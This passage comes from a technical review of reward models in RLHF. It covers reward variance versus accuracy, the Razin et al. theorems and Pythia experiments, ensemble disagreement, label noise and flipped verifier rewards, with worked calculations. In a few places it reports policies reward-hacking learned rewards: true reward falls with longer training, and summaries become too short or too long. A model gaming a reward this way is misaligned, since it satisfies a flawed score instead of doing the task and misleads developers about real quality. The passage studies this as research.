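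These experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback. They show that the starting policy can keep rewards from varying. A learned reward model can also do this.

### Accuracy and separation

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the scores. Take four equally likely responses with true rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and two reward models:

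| | Scores given | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02 | 6 of 6 | 0.00025 |
| Model B | 2, −1.1, −1, −0.9 | 3 of 6 | 1.69 |

Model B scores the best response highest but ranks the other three in reverse order. If the policy has one logit per response, training on B initially raises the true reward 57 times as fast as training on A. A developer who sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one would do at least as well with A, because that method needs only a correct ranking.

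With its scores multiplied by 100, A would be the faster teacher, which is why comparisons of reward variance need normalised scores.

Razin and colleagues (2025) prove three theorems about reward models and training speed. One gives a lower limit on the time $t_g$ needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by an amount $g$:

$$t_g \ge \frac{\min\{1-e^{-g/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2\gamma^2}\; \bar v^{-1/3}$$

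Here $\bar v$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $\gamma$ is now the largest value the logits' sensitivity reaches during training. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

A small initial gradient would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The proof therefore also shows that the gradient can only grow slowly when reward variance is low. The proof still has a gap, because $\gamma$ could increase during training and weaken the limit.

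Another theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that achieves it fast. The accurate model in the proof gives the responses tiny score gaps, like Model A, and the inaccurate one resembles Model B. With $n$ possible responses, the inaccurate model ranks only a fraction $2/n$ of the pairs correctly, or 0.2% if there are 1,000 responses. It can still guide training because it always gives the highest score to one response that is good enough to achieve the gain. The time it needs is inversely proportional to how often the starting policy gives that response.

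The remaining theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy. Suppose two responses are both excellent, and each reward model gives +1 to a different one and −1 to everything else. A policy that already gives the first response fairly often learns quickly from the model that rewards it. With the other reward model, almost everything the policy samples scores −1, so it can take arbitrarily long to improve. The reverse is true for a policy that favours the second response, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

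### What a lower limit on training time leaves open

All three theorems assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps. The two comparisons between reward models also assume a *tabular* policy, which has a separate logit for every possible response, so what it learns about one response does not carry over to similar ones. Real language models share parameters across responses and prompts.

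The limit rules out fast training when variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast training when variance is high. Later papers have blurred this distinction. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, take the theorem to show that higher variance leads to faster training. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) treats the cube root as a scaling law and writes training time as a constant multiplied by $\bar v^{-1/3}$. It uses the result to justify giving more rollouts to prompts with high reward variance.

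The exponent depends on the setting. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that grows as $\bar v^{-1/2}$. For linear models with unrelated inputs, the 2023 paper found that the time to learn the correct label grows at least as fast as the inverse of the variance. If the variance drops a thousandfold, the three limits rise by factors of 10, about 32 and 1,000. These limits don't predict how long an actual run will take.

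A guarantee in the other direction would need a minimum rate of progress. *MMR1* gives one for REINFORCE, where the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. But the constant of proportionality depends on the policy and can be tiny. For example, if a tabular policy spreads its probability evenly over a million responses, the squared length of the gradient is the reward variance divided by a million.

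The theorems are also about training time rather than the number of rollouts. If a reward model's scores were a thousand times too small but otherwise correct, the gradient and its sampling noise would shrink together, and the developer could compensate with a larger step size and a weaker KL penalty. The number of rollouts needed to estimate the gradient's direction would stay the same. Low variance requires extra rollouts when good responses are rare, when only some prompts are affected, or when the scores contain errors that don't shrink with the real differences.

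### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after supervised training on 10,000 examples. Because human labels are expensive, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and relabelled the preferences with ArmoRM. They trained reward models on about 33,000 examples and used the prompts from another 8,300 for reinforcement learning.

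To obtain reward models that differed in variance and accuracy, the team trained five on different mixtures of pairs sampled from the Pythia policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, which came from other models. They constructed a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, so that it ranked every pair correctly but barely separated the responses on those prompts.

The team then rescaled each model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. This total variance includes differences between prompts, which a baseline removes. The reward variances below are therefore roughly the share of each model's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt.

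| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

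The team trained the policy with RLOO, using two rollouts per prompt and three runs for each reward model. Training on the artificial model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (here, an epoch is half a pass over the prompts), training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

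After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward across the six models. Accuracy correlated negatively with this gain, at −0.283 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.507 on the UltraFeedback responses. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940.

Variance correlated even more strongly with the gain in the learned reward (0.982), but a reward model that spreads its scores more widely within each prompt will show a larger gain for the same change in the policy. The true reward is on the same scale for every run, so the correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward is the better test.

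The negative result for accuracy depends on the artificial model. Among the five ordinarily trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the models in exactly the same order, so the experiment cannot show which matters more for reward models that a developer would normally train. The artificial model proves that variance and accuracy need not go together, but only because it was built that way. It provides almost no training signal on half of the prompts and works nearly normally on the rest, where its reward variance averages about 0.22. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely undo the shrinking of reward differences, but the team did not run this experiment with GRPO.

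Low variance was a handicap mainly early in training. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than with direct training on the true reward, and it sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward while moving the policy less from its starting point. Early progress matters because developers usually run reinforcement learning for only a few epochs, but measuring after one epoch favours reward models that produce quick gains over those that lead to better policies with longer training.

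### Repeat experiments

The team repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B. Each correlation below is with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and accuracy is measured on both kinds of response together.

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.397 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.125 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised training on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | −0.235 | 0.286 |
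| Pythia-1B, a different true reward | 0.391 | 0.057 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, a different way of rescaling scores | 0.279 | 0.248 | 0.808 |

With six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The main result for variance is barely above that threshold, and the repeats are all well below it. The results for the average of variance and accuracy are much stronger, except in the experiment with supervised training on UltraFeedback. In that experiment, the five ordinary reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so differences in variance could explain little. The evidence is therefore stronger for checking both properties than for using variance alone.

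In the last row's experiment, the team divided each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, which made the average variance during training the same for every model. The theorem's limit then no longer distinguishes between the models, yet the variance on the original scale still had a correlation of 0.936 with the gain in the learned reward. The team takes this as a sign that the relationship does not depend on the method of rescaling, but something other than the average variance must then have produced the differences in gain. One candidate is how evenly the variance is spread over prompts, since a single rescaling factor cannot restore variance on the half of the prompts where the artificial model barely separates responses.

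Later work more firmly supports the claim that accuracy is a poor guide. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models, none of them built as a counterexample. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward, again measured by ArmoRM, stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

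A version of accuracy that takes the policy into account does not count a ranking mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training will normally push that response down anyway. This measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with the gain did not exceed 0.4 either.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

To test the theorem about different policies, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained six policies with each of four public reward models. On RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, GRM-Llama scored 90.9, GRM-Gemma 88.4, RM-Tulu 74.5 and RM-Gemma 65.4. The table gives the gain in true reward.

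| Policy | GRM-Llama | GRM-Gemma | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes from one policy to another. RM-Tulu, for example, was clearly ahead on Llama-3.2-1B but not on the 3-billion-parameter version. But the benchmark leader, GRM-Llama, still came first on four of the six policies, and several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have lost little performance on most of these policies.

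Reward variance alone is not enough to judge a reward model. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance of the four on every policy, and training with it always produced the largest gain in its own score but never the largest gain in true reward. On Llama-3.2-1B, training with RM-Gemma raised its own score by 0.898 and the true reward by 0.274, while training with RM-Tulu raised its own score by 0.743 and the true reward by 0.320. RM-Gemma was also the least accurate of the four on the policies' own responses, so part of the spread in its scores was error.

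In repeat runs with GRPO on three of the policies, high variance again brought no advantage. On Pythia-1B, the GRM-Gemma reward model had the lowest variance, 0.405, and gave the largest gain in true reward, 0.131. GRM-Llama had a variance of 0.528 and gave the smallest gain, 0.067.

### Attempts to raise the variance

In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that multiplying all the scores by a constant to spread them further apart made no difference to the trends. A larger multiplier increases the noise in the gradient estimate as much as the signal. They suggested training reward models to leave a wider margin between preferred and rejected responses, but left open which method is best.

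Yang and colleagues adjust the scores after the reward model produces them. For each group of responses, their method maximizes the variance of the scores while keeping the same average, staying within fixed limits and never reversing the original order. They prove that the solution contains at most three different values: the upper limit, the lower limit and one value in between.

Suppose four equally likely responses score 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.4, and the limits are 1 and −1. The adjusted scores are 1, 1, −0.6 and −1, which raises the variance from 0.13 to 0.83. But the best two responses now tie, so the method keeps the order only in a weak sense, and the training signal no longer separates those two.

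The team used the method within GRPO to train a Pythia policy, with GRM-Gemma and GRM-Llama as reward models and ArmoRM as the true reward. Averaged over four runs, the true reward rose faster than with ordinary GRPO, and the method added negligible computation. They present this as confirmation that higher variance speeds up training.

But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any overall increase in spread. In the example, the advantages change from 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39 to 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21. Their standard deviation is 1 in both cases, but the advantages of the two middle responses are now much further from zero. The improvement must come from this change in relative sizes, and it may not carry over to reward models that make more mistakes about which responses belong in the upper half. The runs made a single pass over the prompts, so they don't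 show whether the improvement lasts.

### When high variance leads to a mediocre response

A policy can get stuck even when the reward scores are correct and their variance is high. In a tabular policy, the gradient for a response's logit is the response's probability multiplied by its advantage, so a common, fairly good response can gain probability much faster than a rare, excellent one.

Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The reward variance is high, at 0.52. Training initially pushes the mediocre response up about 175 times as strongly as the excellent one. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, the variance falls close to zero, and progress stalls.

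Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start, and that a wrong reward can shorten it. If the reward model in the example gave the mediocre response −1 instead of 0.8, the initial variance would drop from 0.52 to 0.004, but only the excellent response would have a positive advantage, and the policy would move straight towards it. The higher-variance reward brings a quick early gain, but the policy reaches the best response sooner with the lower-variance reward. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which limits how fast the average reward can rise by a fixed amount and does not cover where training ends up.

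The proof assumes exact gradients and unrelated responses. If the excellent and mediocre responses have enough in common, learning one can help the policy learn the other, so it may avoid getting stuck.

The team found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. Partial credit usually increases the reward variance. If the policy follows one instruction 60% of the time and the other 2% of the time, independently, the variance is 0.065 with partial credit and 0.012 without. But when one instruction was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit and learned both with the stricter reward. In some other runs with one easy and one hard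 instruction, however, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit and failed with the stricter reward.

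## Where errors in a learned reward come from and how large they are

A reward model can separate responses widely and still be wrong about which is better, as the results with RM-Gemma showed.

Averaging $k$ scores of the same response divides the variance of an error by $k$ if the error changes every time the developer scores the response. A fixed error appears in every score, so averaging does not reduce it.

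The effect of an error also depends on whether different responses share it. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt two points too high, subtracting a baseline removes the error. If it overscores only the long responses, more rollouts don't help, because every long response gets the same undeserved advantage and the policy learns to write longer responses. Unrelated errors tend to cancel over many different responses.

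| Source of error | Does rescoring the same response change it? | Do other responses share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who disagree or err | No, once the reward model has learned from the labels | Yes, if they resemble the mislabelled ones |
| Finite comparison set | No | Yes, if they have the same unfamiliar features |
| Randomness in reward-model training | No | To a large extent |
| Sampling of a judge's written verdict | Yes | No |
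| Drift of the policy | No | Yes, if they have the features the policy has drifted towards |

### Annotators who disagree or err

A reward model can be correct even when annotators disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response is better by one point, each annotator picks it 73% of the time, and two annotators agree 61% of the time. A reward model with exactly the right scores would match only 73% of those labels. With enough comparisons, the rate of disagreement shows that the gap is one point rather than three.

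Careless mistakes distort the scores. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, a response that is three points better wins 86% of its comparisons instead of 95%, and the fitted gap is only 1.8 points. Random flips shrink the gaps but preserve the order, given enough data. But if annotators get a particular kind of comparison wrong more than half the time, the reward model learns the wrong order, and more labels from the same people will not correct it.

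People sometimes disagree about responses because their tastes differ, and a single score per response cannot capture this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which response suits a particular person. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Larger models were not always more accurate, as a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored between 66% and 75% and the 20-billion-parameter version between 63% and 67%. These figures measure how well models predict individual preferences, not how often annotators agree. Collecting labels from more people would not remove the error caused by differing tastes, since a user with unusual tastes would still get the majority's score.

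### Why error rates vary by example

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two pairs of replies. In the first, a user asks for a 10 AM appointment and one reply changes it to 2 PM, so nearly all annotators should agree on which is better. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and annotators can reasonably disagree.

Their analysis uses labels on single responses, such as likes, instead of comparisons. A good response $x$ gets a bad label with probability $\mu(x)$, and a bad one gets a good label with probability $\nu(x)$. If $\rho(x)$ is whichever of these rates applies, the expected training loss on that response is

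$$\big(1-\rho(x)\big)\,\ell_{\text{correct}} + \rho(x)\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two losses compare the model's prediction with the correct label and with its opposite. When $\rho(x)$ is above one half, the wrong label has more influence than the right one.

A developer who knew both rates could remove this bias by replacing each label $r$, which is 0 or 1, with $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a label of 1 becomes 1.29 and a label of 0 becomes −0.14. Good responses then average exactly 1 and bad ones 0. When labels are very unreliable, the corrected values are still right on average but extremely noisy. If both rates are 45%, for example, the values are 5.5 and −4.5.

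CleanRM estimates the rates from a small set of trusted labels. It adjusts the rates until the corrected labels match the trusted ones on responses with similar text. The tests used three public datasets, with 5% of the training labels kept clean and some of the others flipped at rates that depended on the response. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

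| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the strongest rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Better reward models also led to safer policies. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained using GRPO had a HarmBench safety score of 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model.

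The noise was artificial, though, and the team designed it to vary by response. The experiment shows that estimating separate rates helps when rates differ, but it does not measure how much they differ among real annotators. The single-rate version also assumes that good and bad responses have the same error rate, which may partly explain its lower scores.

How much damage a label error does also depends on which comparison it affects. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated control tasks, not language models. They trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips of movement, with between 10% and 40% of the labels flipped. In some sets they flipped labels at random, and in others they concentrated the errors on particular pairs, such as clips that looked alike or that the reward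 model scored nearly equally.

On a task where a simulated cheetah learned to run, randomly flipping 40% of the labels left an average return of 309. Flipping the labels on the most similar clips reduced it to 270, and flipping those on pairs the reward model scored nearly equally reduced it to 2. On a walking task, the return was 360 with flips on similar clips and 120 with random flips. Mislabeling two nearly identical clips usually does little harm, but mislabeling a pair with nearly equal scores can determine what the reward model learns. The pattern varied across tasks, and each result averages only five runs.

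RIME, the training method in these runs, looks for labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions. Errors on pairs with nearly equal scores don't produce such conflicts. In 94% of the cheetah settings, RIME was not the best of the four methods tested, even though the other three don't look for wrong labels.

AI annotators also tend to err when the two items in a pair are similar. In a pole-balancing task, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model chose wrongly 46% of the time, mostly between similar images. The policy trained using its choices still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. But two larger models, with error rates of 7% and 0.8%, led to worse returns than random errors at the same rates, and these results come from only one run per model.

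### A finite set of comparisons

Even perfect annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of possible responses. If the comparisons include few answers with tables, the reward model has to extrapolate to them from other kinds of text. Once the model is trained, its error on a given answer is fixed, and other answers with tables are likely to have a similar error.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating the uncertainty in a learned reward. The quality of the estimates depended most on the reward model's size and starting parameters, and the paper recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

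More data can help most where a reward model is weakest. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes hard pairs in which the wrong answer has the more appealing style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), training on 40 million pairs raised the accuracy of Skywork's reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B from 86.5% to 93.5% on hard pairs, but only from 97.0% to 97.6% on easy pairs.

An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on easy pairs and 42.1% on hard ones. The second score is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so many of the model's errors were systematic. *Patterning in Practice* trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Skywork's earlier preference data, and it scored almost the same on hard pairs (42.4%), which suggests that the bias came from the data.

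### Ten reward models trained on the same data

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much reward models differ when trained with identical data and settings. Ten such models scored the same responses from RewardBench. On a scale from 1 to 20, the scores for a given response typically had a standard deviation of about 2.

The ten models were less independent than this suggests. The team first trained one complete reward model, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using a mixture of public preference datasets. They then froze its main body, added nine output layers to the original one, and trained all ten on the same data. Each output layer is a list of 2,048 weights that turns the model's internal state into a score, so the ten models differ only in this last step.

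The table gives the average variance across the ten models for the preferred response's score and for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. The last column uses the other two to estimate the correlation between the models' deviations on the two responses, assuming that both scores have the same variance.

| RewardBench category | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap | Implied correlation |
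|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 0.72 |

If the deviations in the two scores were independent, the variance of the gap would be about twice that of a single score, or between 8 and 11. The actual variance of the gap is much smaller, so most of the spread is common to both responses, and a baseline would remove that shared part. The Bradley–Terry loss does not correct offsets common to both responses.

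Even the variance of the gap may depend little on the data. The learning rate decays from 0.00001 over 2,060 steps, so the optimiser can move each weight by only about 0.01, while weights in a new layer often start at around 0.02 in size. If the team used a standard starting distribution, much of the variance could come from the random starting values. This would also explain why the gaps vary least on reasoning problems, where the two responses are often nearly identical.

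The result appears again in Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, but it is the same experiment, not a replication.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made their reward models more independent by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuning each one five times on the same preferences. The resulting 25 models had almost the same accuracy. On a summarisation task, the 3-billion-parameter versions averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

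### What an ensemble's spread measures

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, usually by averaging. Suppose each of $J$ models makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is independent for each. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

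Disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If ten models share a common error with variance 4 and have individual errors with variance 1, disagreement is 0.9 and the average score has an error variance of 4.1. If they have no common error and their individual errors have variance 10, disagreement is 9 but the average score has an error variance of 1, so the second ensemble is more accurate even though its disagreement is ten times as large.

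More scores from the same reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. If five models all give a long answer an 8, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five may be adding three points for length. The scores are the same either way, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as a verified answer.

Outside evidence can be unreliable too. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, which they had held out of their ensembles as references. The two ranked answers to school mathematics problems fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. Measured against a held-out reference of this kind, an ensemble of four models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. This measurement can't distinguish independent errors in the reference from an error shared by the ensemble's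 models, so the true figure may be higher than 1.5.

Averaging still helped somewhat. In a test with 32 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, the average of five reward models picked a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with about 7% for a single model. At least one candidate was correct on 37% of the problems.

The spread in scores across the ten Gemma models reflects only differences between their output layers. It does not capture errors in the shared body of the model or in the preference data. Developers use disagreement between models to penalise uncertain rewards and to choose what humans should label, but low disagreement does not guarantee a correct score.

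### Judges that write out a verdict

Some reward models are language models that write an assessment and then give a score or name a winner. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) distinguishes these generative reward models from scalar ones, which output a number directly. Unlike a scalar model, a generative model usually samples its words at random, so it can reach different verdicts when it judges the same response more than once.

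This part of the error shrinks with repetition. If a judge picks one of two responses 70% of the time, a majority vote over nine independent verdicts picks it 90% of the time, whether or not it is the better response. Having the judge always take the most likely next word removes the randomness, which makes the verdict repeatable but no more accurate.

Judges can also favour whichever response comes first. Repeating the verdict in the same order doesn't average out this error, but swapping the responses reverses it. *LegalRewardBench* therefore judges each pair in both orders and averages the results. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled eight verdicts in each order and took a majority vote. Swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for long or confident answers, because that preference doesn't depend on position.

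### How accurate current reward models are

In a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*, the best scalar reward model was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison also includes a generative judge that follows written evaluation instructions.

| Benchmark | Skywork, scalar | Skill-RM, generative |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench | 92.8% | 91.5% |
| JudgeBench | 80.0% | 82.1% |

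JudgeBench tests whether a model can recognise the objectively correct answer, whereas RewardBench 2 covers a range of skills. On the original RewardBench, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6% for its best model. Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower on average, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). Part of the drop comes from the format, which mostly requires picking the best of four responses instead of the better of two (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). If the best response's comparisons with the other three were independent, a score of 84.1% would correspond to about 94% on each.

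A reward model's accuracy can differ widely between types of prompt, which an average doesn't show. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) found that a Skywork reward model was right on 96.7% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 but only 64.1% of those on following precise instructions. The model's developers had trained it on a dedicated set of safety comparisons.

Accuracy also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. When Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM's preferences on RewardBench 2 as the correct labels, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model matched 71% of them. On human preferences, a small reward model trained on little data can do much worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model and twenty output layers on top of it on about 9,200 human comparisons. The layers correctly predicted an average of 58.6% of held-out human choices.

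### When the policy moves away from the data

Benchmarks test a reward model on fixed responses. During reinforcement learning, the reward model's error on any particular response stays the same, but the policy begins to write responses on which the errors are larger. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on other models' responses was already much less accurate on the policy's own responses before reinforcement learning began.

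Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per text from the policy every 2,000 training steps and checked how similarly their reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training continued, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated how often policies end up worse than the starting model as they drift from it. They trained each policy with PPO, using one of their twenty output layers as the reward, and judged the results with a separate reward model fitted to human preferences. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the chance of ending up worse was 28% within a KL divergence of 0.5 from the starting model and 64% within 8. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the corresponding chances were 16% and 38%. Policies that had drifted further had often also trained longer, so distance may not be the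 only cause.

Some of the error comes from selecting responses by their scores. If 32 equally good responses have scores with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the highest-scoring response will be overrated by about two standard deviations of the error on average. Reinforcement learning similarly favours overrated responses, so errors that average zero over the starting policy's responses may not average zero later in training.

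Errors can also depend on which policy wrote the response. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution by estimating the chance that the final answer will be correct. That chance is lower if a weaker model has to finish the solution, but the reward model isn't given the identity of the model writing it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker models and harder problems. Subtracting a baseline removes only the part of the overestimate that is the same for all the rollouts being compared.

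Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues but did not eliminate it. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in the ensemble made similar errors on these responses, so averaging their scores did not remove the incentive to write them.

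## How reward errors slow the update

An error in the reward can change the average gradient or only add scatter around it. The effect can be calculated exactly for two simple kinds of error, a random amount added to a score and a random flip of a right-or-wrong reward. Both calculations assume that errors are independent across rollouts. For flips, the chance of an error may depend on whether the response is correct, but on nothing else about it. A judge that samples its written verdict comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions. A fixed reward model comes close only while the policy keeps producing different responses with unrelated errors.

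### Noise added to a score

Suppose the observed reward is $\tilde r = r + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every response and has standard deviation $\tau$. Write $s$ for a rollout's update direction, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $b$ for the baseline. The gradient estimate from one rollout is then

$$(\tilde r - b)\,s = (r-b)\,s + \varepsilon s$$

The last term averages zero, so the average gradient stays the same. The variance rises by $\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$.

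In the earlier worked example, the good response had a probability of 0.1 and scored one point more than the bad one. The update direction was 0.9 after a good rollout and −0.1 after a bad one, so

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = 0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$$

With clean rewards and the mean as the baseline, the gradient was 0.09 and the variance 0.0576, so the standard error equals the gradient at $0.0576/0.09^2 \approx 7$ rollouts. Reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gap between the two responses' rewards, adds $1^2 \times 0.09$ to the variance and raises the number of rollouts needed to $(0.0576+0.09)/0.09^2 \approx 18$.

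For other noise levels $\tau$, the number of rollouts is $7.1 + 11.1\tau^2$. Noise of 0.3 adds about one rollout, while noise of 3 raises the total to 107.

### Flipped rewards

A verifier that marks answers right or wrong can make two mistakes. It rejects a right answer with probability $\delta_{FN}$ (a false negative) and accepts a wrong one with probability $\delta_{FP}$ (a false positive). Youden's index, $J = 1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}$, is the gap between how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the correct reward $r$ is 1 or 0, the average observed reward is

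$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \delta_{FP} + J\,r$$

The baseline removes the constant $\delta_{FP}$ and leaves the clean signal multiplied by $J$, so the average gradient shrinks by a factor of $J$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that this scaling is exact only for advantages that subtract the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces another factor.

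Flips also add scatter. If the verifier flips a share $f$ of all rewards, right and wrong alike, then $J = 1-2f$, and each observed reward varies around its average with variance $f(1-f)$. In the worked example, the variance of the estimate is

$$J^2 \times 0.0576 + f(1-f) \times 0.09$$

For 20% flips this is $0.36 \times 0.0576 + 0.16 \times 0.09 = 0.0351$, and for 40% it is $0.04 \times 0.0576 + 0.24 \times 0.09 = 0.0239$.

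| Rewards | Average gradient | Variance | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.09 | 0.0576 | about 7 |
| Added noise, standard deviation 1 | 0.09 | 0.1476 | about 18 |
| 20% flipped | 0.054 | 0.0351 | about 12 |
| 40% flipped | 0.018 | 0.0239 | about 74 |

With flips, the gradient shrinks faster than its standard error, so the gradient estimate is noisier relative to its size. A developer who tracked only the gradient variance would think that training had become more stable, because the variance is lower with flips than with clean rewards.

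Dividing the observed rewards by $J$ restores the average gradient and turns the flips into added noise with variance $f(1-f)/J^2$. Flipping 20% of the rewards therefore requires as many rollouts as adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.67, and flipping 40% requires as many as adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.45. The number of rollouts needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%. The example needs about 282 rollouts at 45%, and no number is enough at 50%. Above 50%, $J$ is negative and the average update points the wrong way.

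### Observed variance mixes signal and error

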